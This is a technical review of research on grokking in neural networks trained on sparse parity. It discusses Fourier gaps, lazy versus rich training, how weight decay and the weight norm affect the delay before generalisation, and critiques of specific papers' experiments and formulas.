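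The loss gradient changes the weight from bit i to a neuron in proportion to the average of y·xᵢ over the strings that activate the neuron. Suppose the relevant bits are x₁, x₂ and x₃, so that y = x₁x₂x₃. For the relevant bit x₁, y·x₁ equals x₂x₃ because the two factors of x₁ cancel. For the distractor x₄, nothing cancels, and y·x₄ equals x₁x₂x₃x₄. The update therefore depends on a product of two bits for a relevant weight and four for a distractor weight.

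Over all possible strings, both products average zero. But a neuron is active on only some strings, and over those the averages can differ from zero. Take strings of eight bits and a neuron whose incoming weights are all 1 and whose bias is −1. It is active when at most three bits are −1, which happens on 93 of the 256 strings. On those 93 strings:

- x₂x₃ is +1 on 49 and −1 on 44, a net push of 5 on the relevant weight
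- x₁x₂x₃x₄ is +1 on 45 and −1 on 48, a net push of −3 on the distractor weight

The same numbers hold for the other relevant bits and the other distractors. For the same kind of neuron on strings of any even length n, the average pushes are

relevant: P₀ / (2(n − 1))

distractor: −3P₀ / (2(n − 1)(n − 3))

where P₀ is the share of strings with equally many +1s and −1s. With 40 bits, P₀ is about 12.5%. The push is then 0.0016 on a relevant weight and −0.00013 on a distractor weight, which is twelve times smaller.

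Barak and colleagues call this difference in size a Fourier gap, because the averages are Fourier coefficients of the function that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. Their formulas are for an even number of relevant bits. With three relevant bits, the average push on every weight of a neuron without a bias can be zero, so the network needs biases to break the symmetry.

The gap does not help every neuron. In the example, the neuron's relevant weights grow if its output weight is positive and shrink if it is negative. With random starting weights, only some neurons begin in a useful direction.

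### How a small advantage builds up

As the relevant weights grow, the neuron's activity depends more on the relevant bits, which strengthens the push on those weights. Suppose the three relevant weights in the 40-bit example have reached 2 while the distractor weights are still 1. The push on each relevant weight is then 0.0103, more than six times its original size. The push on each distractor weight has also grown, but only to −0.0016.

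Barak and colleagues could follow this growth exactly in a simplified network, the disjoint-PolyNet. It divides the input into k blocks with one relevant bit in each, computes a weighted sum for each block and multiplies the sums together. They trained it on the loss −y·f(x), which always rewards a larger output on the correct side. Averaged over all possible strings, the gradient on every distractor weight is exactly zero. The gradient on a relevant weight is proportional to the product of the other relevant weights. If there are three blocks and all the weights start at 1, each relevant weight w follows

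dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t)

The table applies this formula to 39 bits in three blocks of 13.

| Time t | Relevant weights | Distractor weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 51% |
| 0.67 | 3 | 1 | 61% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1 | 81% |
| 0.86 | 7 | 1 | 94% |
| 0.89 | 9 | 1 | 99% |

The relevant weights triple in the first two thirds of training, but accuracy rises by only ten percentage points. Longer strings make the plateau flatter, because each block has more irrelevant bits obscuring the relevant one. With 3,003 bits, accuracy stays below 51% for about nine tenths of training. Barak and colleagues prove that this share approaches 100% as the strings get longer, for any fixed number of relevant bits that is at least three.

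The distractor weights never shrink in this model. The network generalises because the relevant weights outgrow them.

### Measuring progress during the plateau

Training seems to make steady progress from its starting weights while accuracy is flat, rather than searching blindly until it happens to hit on the right bits. A blind search would succeed almost at once in some runs, but Barak and colleagues saw no successes near the start in a million trials of a small case. Runs that shared starting weights also took similar times to succeed, even when they trained on different random batches.

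To make this progress visible, they tracked the largest change in any of a neuron's incoming weights since the start of training:

ρ = maxᵢ |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|

The reasoning is that random batches push each weight back and forth, while the Fourier gap also pushes the relevant weights steadily in one direction. The steady movement grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the random movement only in proportion to the square root of that number, so the steady movement eventually becomes larger. For the 40-bit neuron above, the two would be equal after about 170,000 examples, or 5,300 batches of 32, if the steady push stayed at its initial strength.

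In their plots, ρ rose during the plateau, and its curve looked different when the network trained on pure noise. They also plotted the individual weights of single neurons and of a ten-neuron network. The loss began to fall visibly only once the relevant weights were larger than all the others.

### Fresh data and fixed training sets

Most of these runs could not have shown grokking, because the network had no fixed set of examples to memorise. In their main experiments, Barak and colleagues drew new random strings for every batch. Performance on the training batches and on new strings stayed flat, then improved at the same time.

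Grokking appeared in separate experiments that trained the network repeatedly on a fixed set of strings, with weight decay. Of the training-set sizes shown, the middle two produced a long gap between fitting the training strings and generalising. *Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about a mathematically simpler task, on which grokking arises only when training reuses the same data.

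Networks thus take a long time to find the relevant bits even when they have nothing to memorise. On a fixed training set, they can reach perfect training accuracy before they find those bits, so the slow search appears as grokking.

The search is also harder to explain when the training set is fixed. With 1,000 strings, chance correlations give each weight of the 40-bit neuron an extra push of about 0.02, thirteen times the push from the Fourier gap. These errors average out over fresh batches but repeat on every pass through a fixed set. The proof that ordinary ReLU networks learn parity this way requires a fresh batch at each step, with a number of examples that grows at least as fast as nᵏ. It therefore does not explain how networks in the fixed-set experiments succeed with far fewer examples.

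### The neural tangent kernel on sparse parity

Weights are not the only way to look for early progress. Researchers also use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. For each input, list the slopes of the network's output with respect to all its weights. The kernel for two inputs x and x′ is the sum of the products of the matching entries:

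K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

If the lists are (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 3), the kernel is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. Because the kernel is positive, a small training step that raises the output on x′ also raises the output on x. If the kernel were zero, the step would leave the output on x almost unchanged.

The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns over the inputs that the network learns at separate speeds. With a squared loss and a fixed kernel, a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue is learned ten times as fast. The leading eigenfunctions are therefore the patterns that the network currently learns fastest. A wide network's random starting weights don't systematically favour any triple of bits, so at first its kernel treats all 9,880 triples nearly alike.

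Bautiste, Bachmann and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Learning Dynamics Under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, tracked the kernel through training. Its eigenfunctions did not align with the relevant bits while the network was overfitting. The leading eigenfunctions later concentrated on those bits, as the network began to generalise.

Even with that timing, the relevant pattern may have developed gradually. If its eigenvalue grows steadily from 1 to 10 while those of several competing patterns stay at 5, it becomes the leading pattern only when it passes 5, almost halfway through its growth. Researchers who tracked only the leading eigenfunctions would see a late change, even though the growth began at the start.

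### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that grokking in general happens because the kernel changes late. They distinguish two ways of training. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the kernel stays almost constant, and the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features:

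f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ stands for the starting weights. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features. In their account, a network that groks first fits the training data lazily, using features poorly suited to the task, and learns better features later.

Multiplying the network's output by a large constant α makes training lazier. If α is 100, the rest of the network needs to change only a hundredth as much to produce the same change in output, so its features barely change before it fits the data.

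Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on a task where the answer is the square of one hidden combination of D inputs. The network's initial kernel has an eigenvalue of 1/D for linear patterns and 2ε/D² for quadratic ones, where ε is a constant in the network's design. With D = 100 and ε = 1, the network learns quadratic patterns, including the right answer, 50 times more slowly than linear ones. It would need about D²/2ε, or 5,000, examples to generalise if its initial features were frozen, but needs far fewer if it can adapt them.

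The network grokked even when trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. A larger α lengthened the delay, and a small α removed it. The overall size of the weights increased during training, so a shift to smaller weights cannot explain the result. A two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay also grokked while its weights grew.

These experiments don't rule out a role for weight decay elsewhere. Boursier and colleagues note that without weight decay the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp, and they suggest that decay may trigger or speed up the move from lazy to rich training.

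Kumar and colleagues expect grokking when the training set is too small for fixed features but large enough for learned ones. For a polynomial of degree k in D inputs, the number of examples needed grows as Dᵏ with fixed features, but can grow only in proportion to D with learned features. If roughly the same rates hold for parity with three relevant bits out of 40, the usual 1,000 examples lie well between 40 and 40³ = 64,000.

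Very small networks have to change their features to solve parity. On 40 bits, a network with ten hidden neurons has only 420 weights and biases. A theorem that Barak and colleagues cite shows that this is too few for any fixed set of features to represent all 9,880 triples reliably. A network with 1,000 neurons has 42,000, so the theorem does not rule out lazy learning there, and the shortage of examples becomes the main obstacle.

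*Li_2* (2026) divides grokking into three stages. The output layer first overfits on features that have hardly changed. The hidden neurons then learn features independently of each other, and finally they influence each other's learning.

### Do features improve before the network generalises?

If the network were strictly lazy until it began to generalise, its hidden layer would not improve during the plateau. *Two Speeds of Learning* tested this on 40-bit parity with three relevant bits, modular addition and permutations. For parity, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,200 strings and a one-block transformer on 1,000 strings.

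They treated the hidden layer's outputs as the network's representation of a string, and the output weights as a separate readout. To judge the representation, they took 30 strings with each label and projected their hidden-layer outputs onto random directions. The critical dimension is roughly the number of random directions at which a flat boundary can separate the two labels half the time. A lower number means a better representation. By a classical result, the critical dimension is about 30 for 60 points whose labels are unrelated to their positions, so a value well below 30 on new strings indicates that the hidden layer has learned something about parity.

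The critical dimension fell gradually through training. Across tasks and architectures, about 20 to 80% of the drop on training strings came before test accuracy began to rise. On test strings, the share was 5 to 50%. The test figures are better evidence of generalising features, since a hidden layer can separate its training strings by memorising them. At the low end of the test range, nearly all of the drop came after test accuracy had begun to rise.

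For parity, they set the start of generalisation at 60% test accuracy, so some of the improvement they count as early may have happened while accuracy was climbing from 50 to 60%. The transformer is weaker evidence than the one-layer network because it grokked with only one of three random seeds.

Meanwhile the readout favoured the training strings. This bias was measured by comparing how well the hidden layer's outputs matched the labels on training and test strings. The match indicates how quickly a new readout would start to learn each set. The difference was largest after the network had fitted the training strings but before it began to generalise.

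The difference between training and test strings was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok. But the comparison run for the one-layer parity network used 5,000 training strings instead of 1,200, smaller starting output weights, and a higher learning rate. A larger training set would normally reduce the difference anyway, so this comparison does not show that a biased readout causes the delay.

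*Two Speeds of Learning* also uses a linear probe, a new readout trained on the frozen hidden layer. If a probe predicts new strings much better than the network does, the hidden layer contains useful information that the network's own readout does not use. The paper discusses probe results only for other tasks, so its argument about parity relies on the critical dimension and the difference between training and test strings.

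These findings count against a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which features stay fixed until generalisation begins. They fit a looser version in which features change slowly at first and faster later. They are also compatible with Bautiste and colleagues' kernel measurements, because a feature can strengthen for a long time before it becomes a leading one.

### Does removing distractor weights start the process or finish it?

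The evidence suggests that the useful features form gradually and that accuracy rises suddenly when they begin to determine the network's predictions. In the disjoint-PolyNet, the relevant weights grow smoothly from the first step, but accuracy rises steeply only once they outweigh the irrelevant ones. Growth can also speed up late in training, as in Merrill and colleagues' networks, where the neurons of the final subnetwork grew rapidly just before test accuracy rose.

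Removing distractor weights therefore seems to come closer to the end of the process than the beginning. A network can find the relevant bits while its distractor weights stay the same size, as the disjoint-PolyNet does. Shrinking those weights then lets the existing signal determine the predictions sooner and on more strings.

In Barak and colleagues' proof for ordinary ReLU networks, weight decay removes the random starting weights, and the gradient provides all the information about which bits matter. In the first training step, weight decay is strong enough to erase all the starting weights, on relevant and distractor bits alike. This leaves only the gradient from that step, which is larger on the relevant bits. After that, training adjusts only the output weights, with no decay.

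On a fixed training set, learning the relevant bits is harder to separate from shrinking the memorising weights. With the hinge loss, the network stops learning the relevant bits once y·f(x) is above 1 for every training string, and resumes only when weight decay has pulled some of these values back below 1. If the network has memorised its training set before finding the relevant bits, the memorising weights may therefore have to shrink for the useful ones to keep growing. With cross-entropy, learning can continue without this shrinkage, though it slows as the outputs grow.

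## When does the delay appear, and when does it not?

Networks trained on sparse parity can generalise late, promptly or never, depending on the training settings. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on their thirty-digit task to explore these settings. Runs with the same settings can turn out differently, so they trained nine networks for each combination of settings.

### Four outcomes as weight decay increases

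The outcome changed as they increased the L1 penalty:

- With too little weight decay, the network memorised the training strings and never got beyond that.
- With more, it memorised first and generalised later, which is grokking.
- With more still, training and test loss fell together, so there was no delay.
- With too much, it learned nothing.

The small model, in which one shared weight helps every training example and each private weight helps only one, suggests why. Assume that the shared weight starts growing late, as parity neurons do, because the network first has to find the relevant bits. With an average hinge loss over N examples, the loss pushes each private weight up with a strength of at most 1/N. It pushes the shared weight up with a strength of at most 1, because all N examples contribute. An L1 penalty pulls every weight down with the same strength λ. For 1,200 examples and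 a learning rate η, this gives four ranges:

| Decay strength λ | Result in the small model |
|---|---|
| So low that 1/(ηλ) steps is longer than the whole run | The private weights fit the data and are still there when training stops |
| Higher, but below 1/1,200 | The private weights fit the data, then fade over about 1/(ηλ) steps |
| Between 1/1,200 and 1 | The private weights cannot grow, but the shared weight can |
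| Above 1 | No weight can grow |

In a real network, each distractor weight affects many strings at once. Chance correlations in 1,200 strings typically give it a gradient about 3% (1/√1,200) as large as that of a useful weight. The range of decay strengths that allows the network to learn the rule but not to memorise would then span a factor of about 35 rather than 1,200. Adam would shift these limits again, because it rescales the gradients.

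In the small model, a network that seems stuck at low weight decay has not trained for long enough. Pearce and colleagues say such networks can't escape overfitting, but a sweep of limited-length runs can't show whether the failure is permanent or the delay is just very long.

### The amount of data and the size of the network

Pearce and colleagues report that the delay also disappears if the training set or the network is the wrong size. The small model may explain the effect of training set size. In that model, weight decay prevents memorising only above a limit of 1 divided by the number of training examples. A decay of 0.001 is too weak with 500 examples, where the limit is 0.002, but strong enough with 1,200, where the limit is about 0.0008. Adding data can therefore remove the delay without any change in weight decay.

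Too little data also prevents grokking, because the network never generalises. Grokking therefore needs an intermediate amount of data, as Kumar and colleagues expect and Barak and colleagues' parity runs suggest.

Network size matters partly because memorising takes capacity. On 40-bit strings, a network with ten hidden neurons probably has too few weights to fit 1,000 arbitrary labels, so it would have to learn the rule or fail on the training strings as well. But a larger network can sometimes generalise more easily. Pearce and colleagues encouraged one network to generalise on modular addition by making it slightly larger, so that it could escape poor solutions, and by adding training data and weight decay. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* finds that adding layers can create or remove grokking even without explicit regularisation.

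### A formula for the length of the delay

In settings that produce grokking, the delay can last from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of steps. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a formula for its length in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. They assume that the memorising solution has larger weights than the generalising one, and that the gradient of the loss is zero once the network fits its training data.

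With no gradient, each training step only applies weight decay:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ

Let V be the sum of the squared weights. Each step multiplies V by (1 − ηλ)², which is about 1 − 2ηλ. If V starts at V_mem when the network fits the training data, then after t steps it is

V = V_mem · e^(−2ηλt)

The network reaches the size of the generalising solution, V_post, after

t = ln(V_mem / V_post) / (2ηλ)

steps. Truong and colleagues state the result up to a constant factor: the delay grows in proportion to 1/(ηλ) and to the logarithm of V_mem/V_post. Doubling the learning rate or the decay halves the delay if the two norms stay the same. Doubling V_mem adds only a fixed number of steps.

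The formula gives how long the weights take to shrink, but not why the smaller weights generalise. Halving every weight and bias in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no output bias divides its output by four and leaves every prediction unchanged. Shrinking all the weights in proportion would therefore never turn a memorising network into a generalising one. The gradient also has to change the direction of the weight vector, and the formula assumes that it has done so by the time V reaches V_post.

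Most of the evidence for the formula comes from one-layer transformers trained on modular addition with AdamW. For addition modulo 97, with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, V was about 4,300 when the networks fitted the training data and about 310 after they generalised. The formula gives a delay of about 1,320 steps, and the measured average was 950. Across 49 runs with seven different moduli, the predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. But the delay varied more with the modulus than the formula predicted. Between the smallest and largest moduli, the measured delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585, while the predicted delay fell only from 1,679 to 1,004.

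Truong and colleagues also measured how quickly V fell, which was about 0.0014 per step. They compare this with ηλ = 0.001 and conclude that AdamW speeds up the shrinkage. However, decay alone reduces the squared weights at a rate of 2ηλ = 0.002, so V fell more slowly than it would have without any gradient. More likely, the gradient of the loss offset part of the decay.

They also varied the strength of weight decay, with ten networks at each setting:

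| Weight decay | Networks that generalised | Average steps to 99% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

Truong and colleagues attribute the failures at weight decays of 0.01 and below to the lack of a gap between the memorising and generalising norms. But those runs lasted only 15,000 steps. At a decay of 0.01, V would need about 100,000 steps to fall to the level at which the networks with a decay of 0.1 generalised, so the formula predicts that these runs would fail even if the gap exists. Longer runs might have succeeded.

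### Fifteen parity runs without a delay

By 2024, sparse parity was an established task for studying grokking. Merrill and colleagues and Pearce and colleagues had both reported a delay on it in 2023, and Fuangkawinsombut (2024) wrote an MIT thesis, *Beyond Memorization*, about the mechanisms of grokking on (n,k) parity. Truong and colleagues then trained 15 networks on the task and found no delay in any of them.

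The parity experiments used three relevant bits in strings of 20, 30 or 40 bits, with five random seeds for each length. Each network was a two-layer perceptron trained using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the same values as in most of the modular addition runs. All 15 networks exceeded 95% accuracy on both training and test strings.

| String length | Average delay in steps | V when the training data were fitted | V at the end | Ratio of end to fit |
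|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 141 | 231 | 1.64 |
| 30 | 0 | 112 | 220 | 1.97 |
| 40 | −120 | 116 | 202 | 1.74 |

With 40-bit strings, the networks reached the accuracy threshold on test strings slightly earlier than on training strings. This can happen by chance if the two accuracies rise together. Truong and colleagues' listed times for individual modular addition runs are all multiples of 200, which suggests that they checked accuracy every 200 steps. If they did the same on parity, an average delay of −120 steps over five runs could mean that three of the runs passed the test threshold one check before the training threshold.

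The formula gives no delay for these runs because V was smaller when the network fitted the training data than at the end. For 40-bit strings, V_mem/V_post is 116/202, or 0.57. Its logarithm is negative, so the formula gives −277 steps, which can't be a waiting time. The weights were already smaller than those of the final solution, so weight decay didn't have to shrink them to that size.

Truong and colleagues regard this as a successful prediction. It is weak support for the formula, for three reasons.

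The formula needs the norm of a memorising solution, and these networks may never have reached one. They were already accurate on new strings when they fitted the training strings, so V_mem is the norm of a network that had largely learned the rule. Training networks of the same kind on random labels, as Varma and colleagues did for modular addition, would give the norm that memorising requires. Because a calculation with that norm could fail, it would be a better test.

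The runs also violate the formula's assumption that the gradient is zero once the network has fitted the data. Weight decay alone would make V fall, but V grew by 64 to 97%, even with a decay of 1, so the gradient was still enlarging the weights. This is possible because a network can pass an accuracy threshold long before its loss reaches zero.

Truong and colleagues' theorem covers only one cause of delay. They present it as proof that grokking under weight decay requires the memorising solution to have a larger weight norm than the generalising one, but they assume that any delay comes from shrinking the weights. On parity, a network can also generalise late because it takes a long time to find the relevant bits. The theorem doesn't rule out such a delay when the norm is rising, and Kumar and colleagues observed grokking with rising norms on other tasks, without weight decay.

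### A conflicting result from an overlapping group

A few months later, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, which shares three of its four authors with the earlier paper, reported that grokking does occur on sparse parity. A fourfold change in the learning rate changed the time to generalise about fourfold, but changed the weight norm at generalisation by only about 3%. That norm did depend on the strength of weight decay and the amount of training data.

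Neither paper fully describes its parity runs, which limits the comparison. Both give a batch size in the settings for modular addition, but those settings may not apply to parity.

| | Truong and colleagues | *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | AdamW | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | Varied over a fourfold range |
| Weight decay | 1 | Varied |
| Batch size (modular addition settings) | 512 | Full training set |
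| String length | 20, 30 and 40 | Not stated |
| Training strings | "Abundant data" | Not stated |
| Reported result | No delay in 15 runs | Grokking |

The papers may disagree less than they appear to. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* defines the grokking time as the first step with at least 90% test accuracy, so even a network that generalises promptly has a grokking time. For parity, the paper doesn't report when the networks fitted their training strings, so it gives no length for the delay.

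cybertronai's informal *Experiment 1* trained a network on 500 strings of 20 bits and described the result as a grokking pattern. Training accuracy rose to about 80% while test accuracy stayed at chance. Test accuracy later reached 99%, after 832 steps. Because the network had not fully fitted its training strings while test accuracy was at chance, this single run shows late learning but not grokking in the strict sense.

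If the conflict is real, the amount of data could plausibly explain it. Truong and colleagues suggest that with abundant data, their networks learned the parity rule directly, without needing a lookup table, but they didn't test this by training on fewer strings. Barak and colleagues' results support the idea. However, *Grokking Can Be Steered* describes 20-bit runs that had no delay with only about 300 training strings, so a small training set is not sufficient for a delay.

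Batch size is another possible explanation. With Adam, random batches give the relevant weights an advantage that they don't have in full-batch training. Random batches of 512 could have helped the earlier networks find the relevant bits before they memorised. Neither paper tested this.

The coding of the bits is a less likely cause. Truong and colleagues used 0/1 coding, while *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* defines the label as a product, which implies ±1 coding. But Pearce and colleagues also used 0/1 coding, and their networks grokked.

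### The same task with and without a delay

The clearest contrast is between the 40-bit runs of Merrill and colleagues and those of Truong and colleagues. Both used three relevant bits and the same nominal rate of weight decay. Merrill and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01, while Truong and colleagues used 0.001 and 1. Under the standard update rule, both settings shrink a weight without a gradient by 0.1% per step. Yet Merrill and colleagues' networks generalised long after fitting the training data, while Truong and colleagues' networks generalised at about the same time as they fitted it.

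The speed of decay alone therefore can't determine whether a delay occurs. The two sets of runs also used different optimisers and probably different amounts of data. Merrill and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 strings.

The effect of weight decay depends on the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent, the loss gradient needed to keep a weight from shrinking is one hundred times as large at a decay of 1 as at a decay of 0.01. AdamW scales up small gradients, so a network can still learn at the stronger setting. Truong and colleagues saw this difference on modular addition. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, all five networks trained with AdamW grokked. With plain gradient descent, the weights shrank almost to zero and none of the networks fitted the training data.

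They conclude that grokking requires an optimiser like AdamW, which can memorise despite strong decay. This is not always true, because Merrill and colleagues observed grokking on parity using plain gradient descent with a decay of 0.01. Plain gradient descent failed on modular addition with a decay one hundred times as strong, but that is weak evidence about how it would behave with less decay.

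Whether sparse parity produces grokking depends on the training setup. A delay appears when the network fits its training strings before it finds the relevant bits, but still finds and uses those bits before training ends. Weight decay, data, network size and optimiser all affect when the network fits the strings and when it finds the bits, so a safe range for one setting may not hold when another changes. Repeating Truong and colleagues' 40-bit runs with 1,000 training strings and no other changes would show whether less data is enough to bring the delay back.

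## Is weight decay the cause of generalisation, or one way to reach it?

The claim that weight decay causes generalisation can mean that a network cannot generalise without weight decay, that it generalises because its total weight norm becomes small, or that it generalises because only a few neurons stay in use. Experiments can separate these claims, for example by holding the total weight norm fixed or by forcing a network to use all its neurons.

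### Can a network generalise without weight decay?

On parity, the answer depends partly on the loss. The hinge loss has zero gradient once every training string has y·f(x) above 1, so it stops changing the weights. A network that is still memorising at that point can generalise only if weight decay or some other pressure keeps changing them.

Cross-entropy alone could also favour the parity rule in principle, although the change might be extremely slow. Its gradient never quite vanishes and keeps favouring larger margins, and *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* refers to a classical bias of gradient descent towards large-margin solutions. In the simplified parity networks of Morwani and colleagues, the largest possible margin requires zero weight on every distractor bit. Kumar and colleagues did observe grokking without weight decay, but on other tasks.

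Penalties other than weight decay can also produce grokking. According to *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* did this with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights, and the L2 norm often grew while the networks generalised. The rank of a weight table is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. If a parity network gives zero weight to all 37 distractors, its table has only three non-zero columns, so its rank is at most 3, whereas a memorising network's table can have a rank of up to 40. The parity solution therefore does well under an L2, L1 or low-rank penalty, so any of these could lead to the same rule on this task.

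A network can even generalise without weight decay if it starts with the right connections. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, tested this on addition modulo 67. They trained a network until it generalised, deleted the smallest 60% of its weights, and reset the rest to their original random values. They then trained this subnetwork, which they call a grokking ticket. Its test accuracy rose at about the same time as the full network's training accuracy, so the delay disappeared. When they deleted a suitable share of the weights, the ticket generalised without weight decay.

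Minegishi and colleagues still found the subnetwork by training a full network with weight decay. They conclude that decay is essential for finding the subnetwork but unnecessary afterwards. Subnetworks they extracted before the full network generalised did not generalise at all.

Parity shows why the right connections can matter so much. Suppose someone deletes every connection from the 37 distractor bits before training, so that weight decay doesn't have to remove them. The network's output then depends on only three bits, which form eight patterns, and 1,000 random strings almost certainly include all eight. Any network that labels its training strings correctly has then also solved the task, so there can be no delay between fitting and generalising.

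Minegishi and colleagues also turned a memorising network on modular addition into a generalising one by removing connections, without changing any of the remaining weights. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives each connection a score, keeps the connections with the highest scores and trains only the scores. The memorising network therefore already contained a subnetwork that generalised.

### Speeding up the weak parts of the gradient

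Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, shortened the delay on parity by changing the gradient. For the hidden layer, the gradient is a table G with one row per neuron and one column per input bit. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits this table into a sum of simple patterns:

G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u lists how strongly the neurons take part in a pattern, each v lists how strongly the input bits do, and s is the pattern's strength. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights fastest along the strongest patterns. Egalitarian gradient descent, or EGD, sets every non-zero strength to 1. If two patterns have strengths of 10 and 0.1, ordinary gradient descent moves a hundred times as fast along the first, while EGD moves equally fast along both.

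The networks had 50 or 100 hidden neurons and were trained on three parity tasks, using the hinge loss and batches of 32. The table gives the number of epochs until test accuracy reached 95%.

| String length and relevant bits | Weight decay | Ordinary gradient descent | EGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 2) | 0.001 | 7,873 | 109 |
| (100, 3) | 0.01 | 1,784 | 115 |
| (50, 4) | 0.01 | 5,273 | 254 |

EGD needed about 15 to 72 times fewer epochs. Each epoch took four to six times as long because of the extra calculation, so total computing time fell by a smaller factor, between 2.5 and 14. The reported times include no measure of variation between runs.

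Weight decay stayed on in all these experiments, so they do not show that parity networks can generalise without it. They do suggest that the EGD networks did not need slow shrinkage of their weights to generalise. Suppose weight decay alone would shrink an unsupported weight to 1% of its original size over the 7,873 epochs of the first ordinary run. At the same rate, the weight would still have 94% of its original size after the 109 epochs that EGD needed.

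This calculation assumes that the optimiser applies weight decay separately, after EGD has changed the gradient, but Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob do not say whether it does. If the penalty is part of the loss, EGD also equalises the penalty's share of the gradient, and could greatly strengthen decay wherever the gradient from the training data is small. Repeating the experiment with weight decay set to zero would settle the matter.

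A simpler version of the method divides each column of the gradient by its norm. Each column belongs to one input bit, so every bit receives a gradient of the same size, whether it is relevant or not. This version reached 95% in 520 epochs with two relevant bits and 120 with three, but failed with four. Its successes are surprising if the network learns to rely on relevant bits only because their gradients are larger. As with Adam, relevant bits probably also benefit from gradients that are more consistent from batch to batch.

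The theory behind EGD needs no weight decay. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob analyse a linear model with two inputs, of which only the first determines the label. The second varies little, with variance ε, but the model can start with a large weight on it. When they train the model with a squared loss, this useless weight shrinks by a factor of

1 − ηε

at every step, where η is the learning rate. Weight decay shrinks an unsupported weight by 1 − ηλ, so in this model the loss does the same job, with ε in place of λ. If η is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the useless weight takes about 4,600 steps to fall to 1% of its starting size. Under an update that equalises the speeds, the factor becomes 1 − η and the same fall takes 44 steps.

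In this model, the training data are enough to drive the useless weight to zero. On parity they are not, because a network with enough neurons can fit its training strings perfectly while still relying on distractors, and the hinge loss then provides no gradient to change its weights. EGD may help mainly by letting the network learn the rule before it reaches that point.

### Does the total weight norm have to fall?

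*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* tests the role of the weight norm directly by holding it fixed. In the main experiment, networks learned addition modulo 59 from 40% of the addition table, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. Networks whose norm was free to change generalised at a norm of about 54.6. In the clamped runs, once a network had memorised the training data, the experimenters multiplied all its weights by a common factor after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The table gives the median number of steps until test accuracy reached 90%, for the lowest and highest of four learning rates.

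| Norm relative to free training | Held norm | Steps at learning rate 0.001 | Steps at learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalised at every norm tested, so none of these values is a threshold that the norm must fall below. But a higher norm greatly lengthened the wait. With ρ for the norm relative to free training, the time to generalise followed

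T ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

up to a norm about 25% above the free value, and grew more slowly beyond that. Each increase of 0.1 in ρ roughly doubled the time. Within a budget of 20,000 steps, the networks held at 1.30 with a learning rate of 0.001 would have seemed unable to generalise.

The clamp also largely cancels weight decay. Decay multiplies all the weights by the same factor, and the clamp then multiplies them all by another factor that restores the total. The networks therefore generalised without any overall shrinkage. However, whenever the gradient enlarges some weights and pushes up the total, the clamp shrinks all of them to compensate. As with weight decay, useful weights can grow only if others shrink. The experiment therefore shows that generalisation does not require the total to fall, but it may still require some weights to shrink as others grow.

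Rescaling the norm once, instead of holding it fixed, changed the time to generalise by at most about 15%, and the norm drifted back afterwards. This counts against the idea that a network generalises as soon as its norm passes through the right value.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* concludes that the norm matters far more than the learning rate, because varying the norm changed the grokking time about 19-fold, while varying the learning rate changed it about twofold. The difference is smaller at lower norms. At the natural norm, raising the learning rate eightfold made the networks generalise more than three times as fast. Still, the norm's effect is disproportionately large, since the norm varied by only about half across the whole table.

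A small norm is not enough for early generalisation either. Minegishi and colleagues shrank all the starting weights of a full network until its norm matched that of their grokking ticket, but the network still generalised much later than the ticket. Matching either the L1 or the L2 norm shortened the delay only slightly.

### The norm on sparse parity

Clamping the norm was less informative on parity. The network took about as long to generalise at a given norm whether the experimenters held it there or a suitable strength of weight decay brought it there, so holding the norm high had the same effect as using weaker decay. We therefore can't tell whether the norm itself determines the time to generalise or whether both depend on how strongly the weights are constrained.

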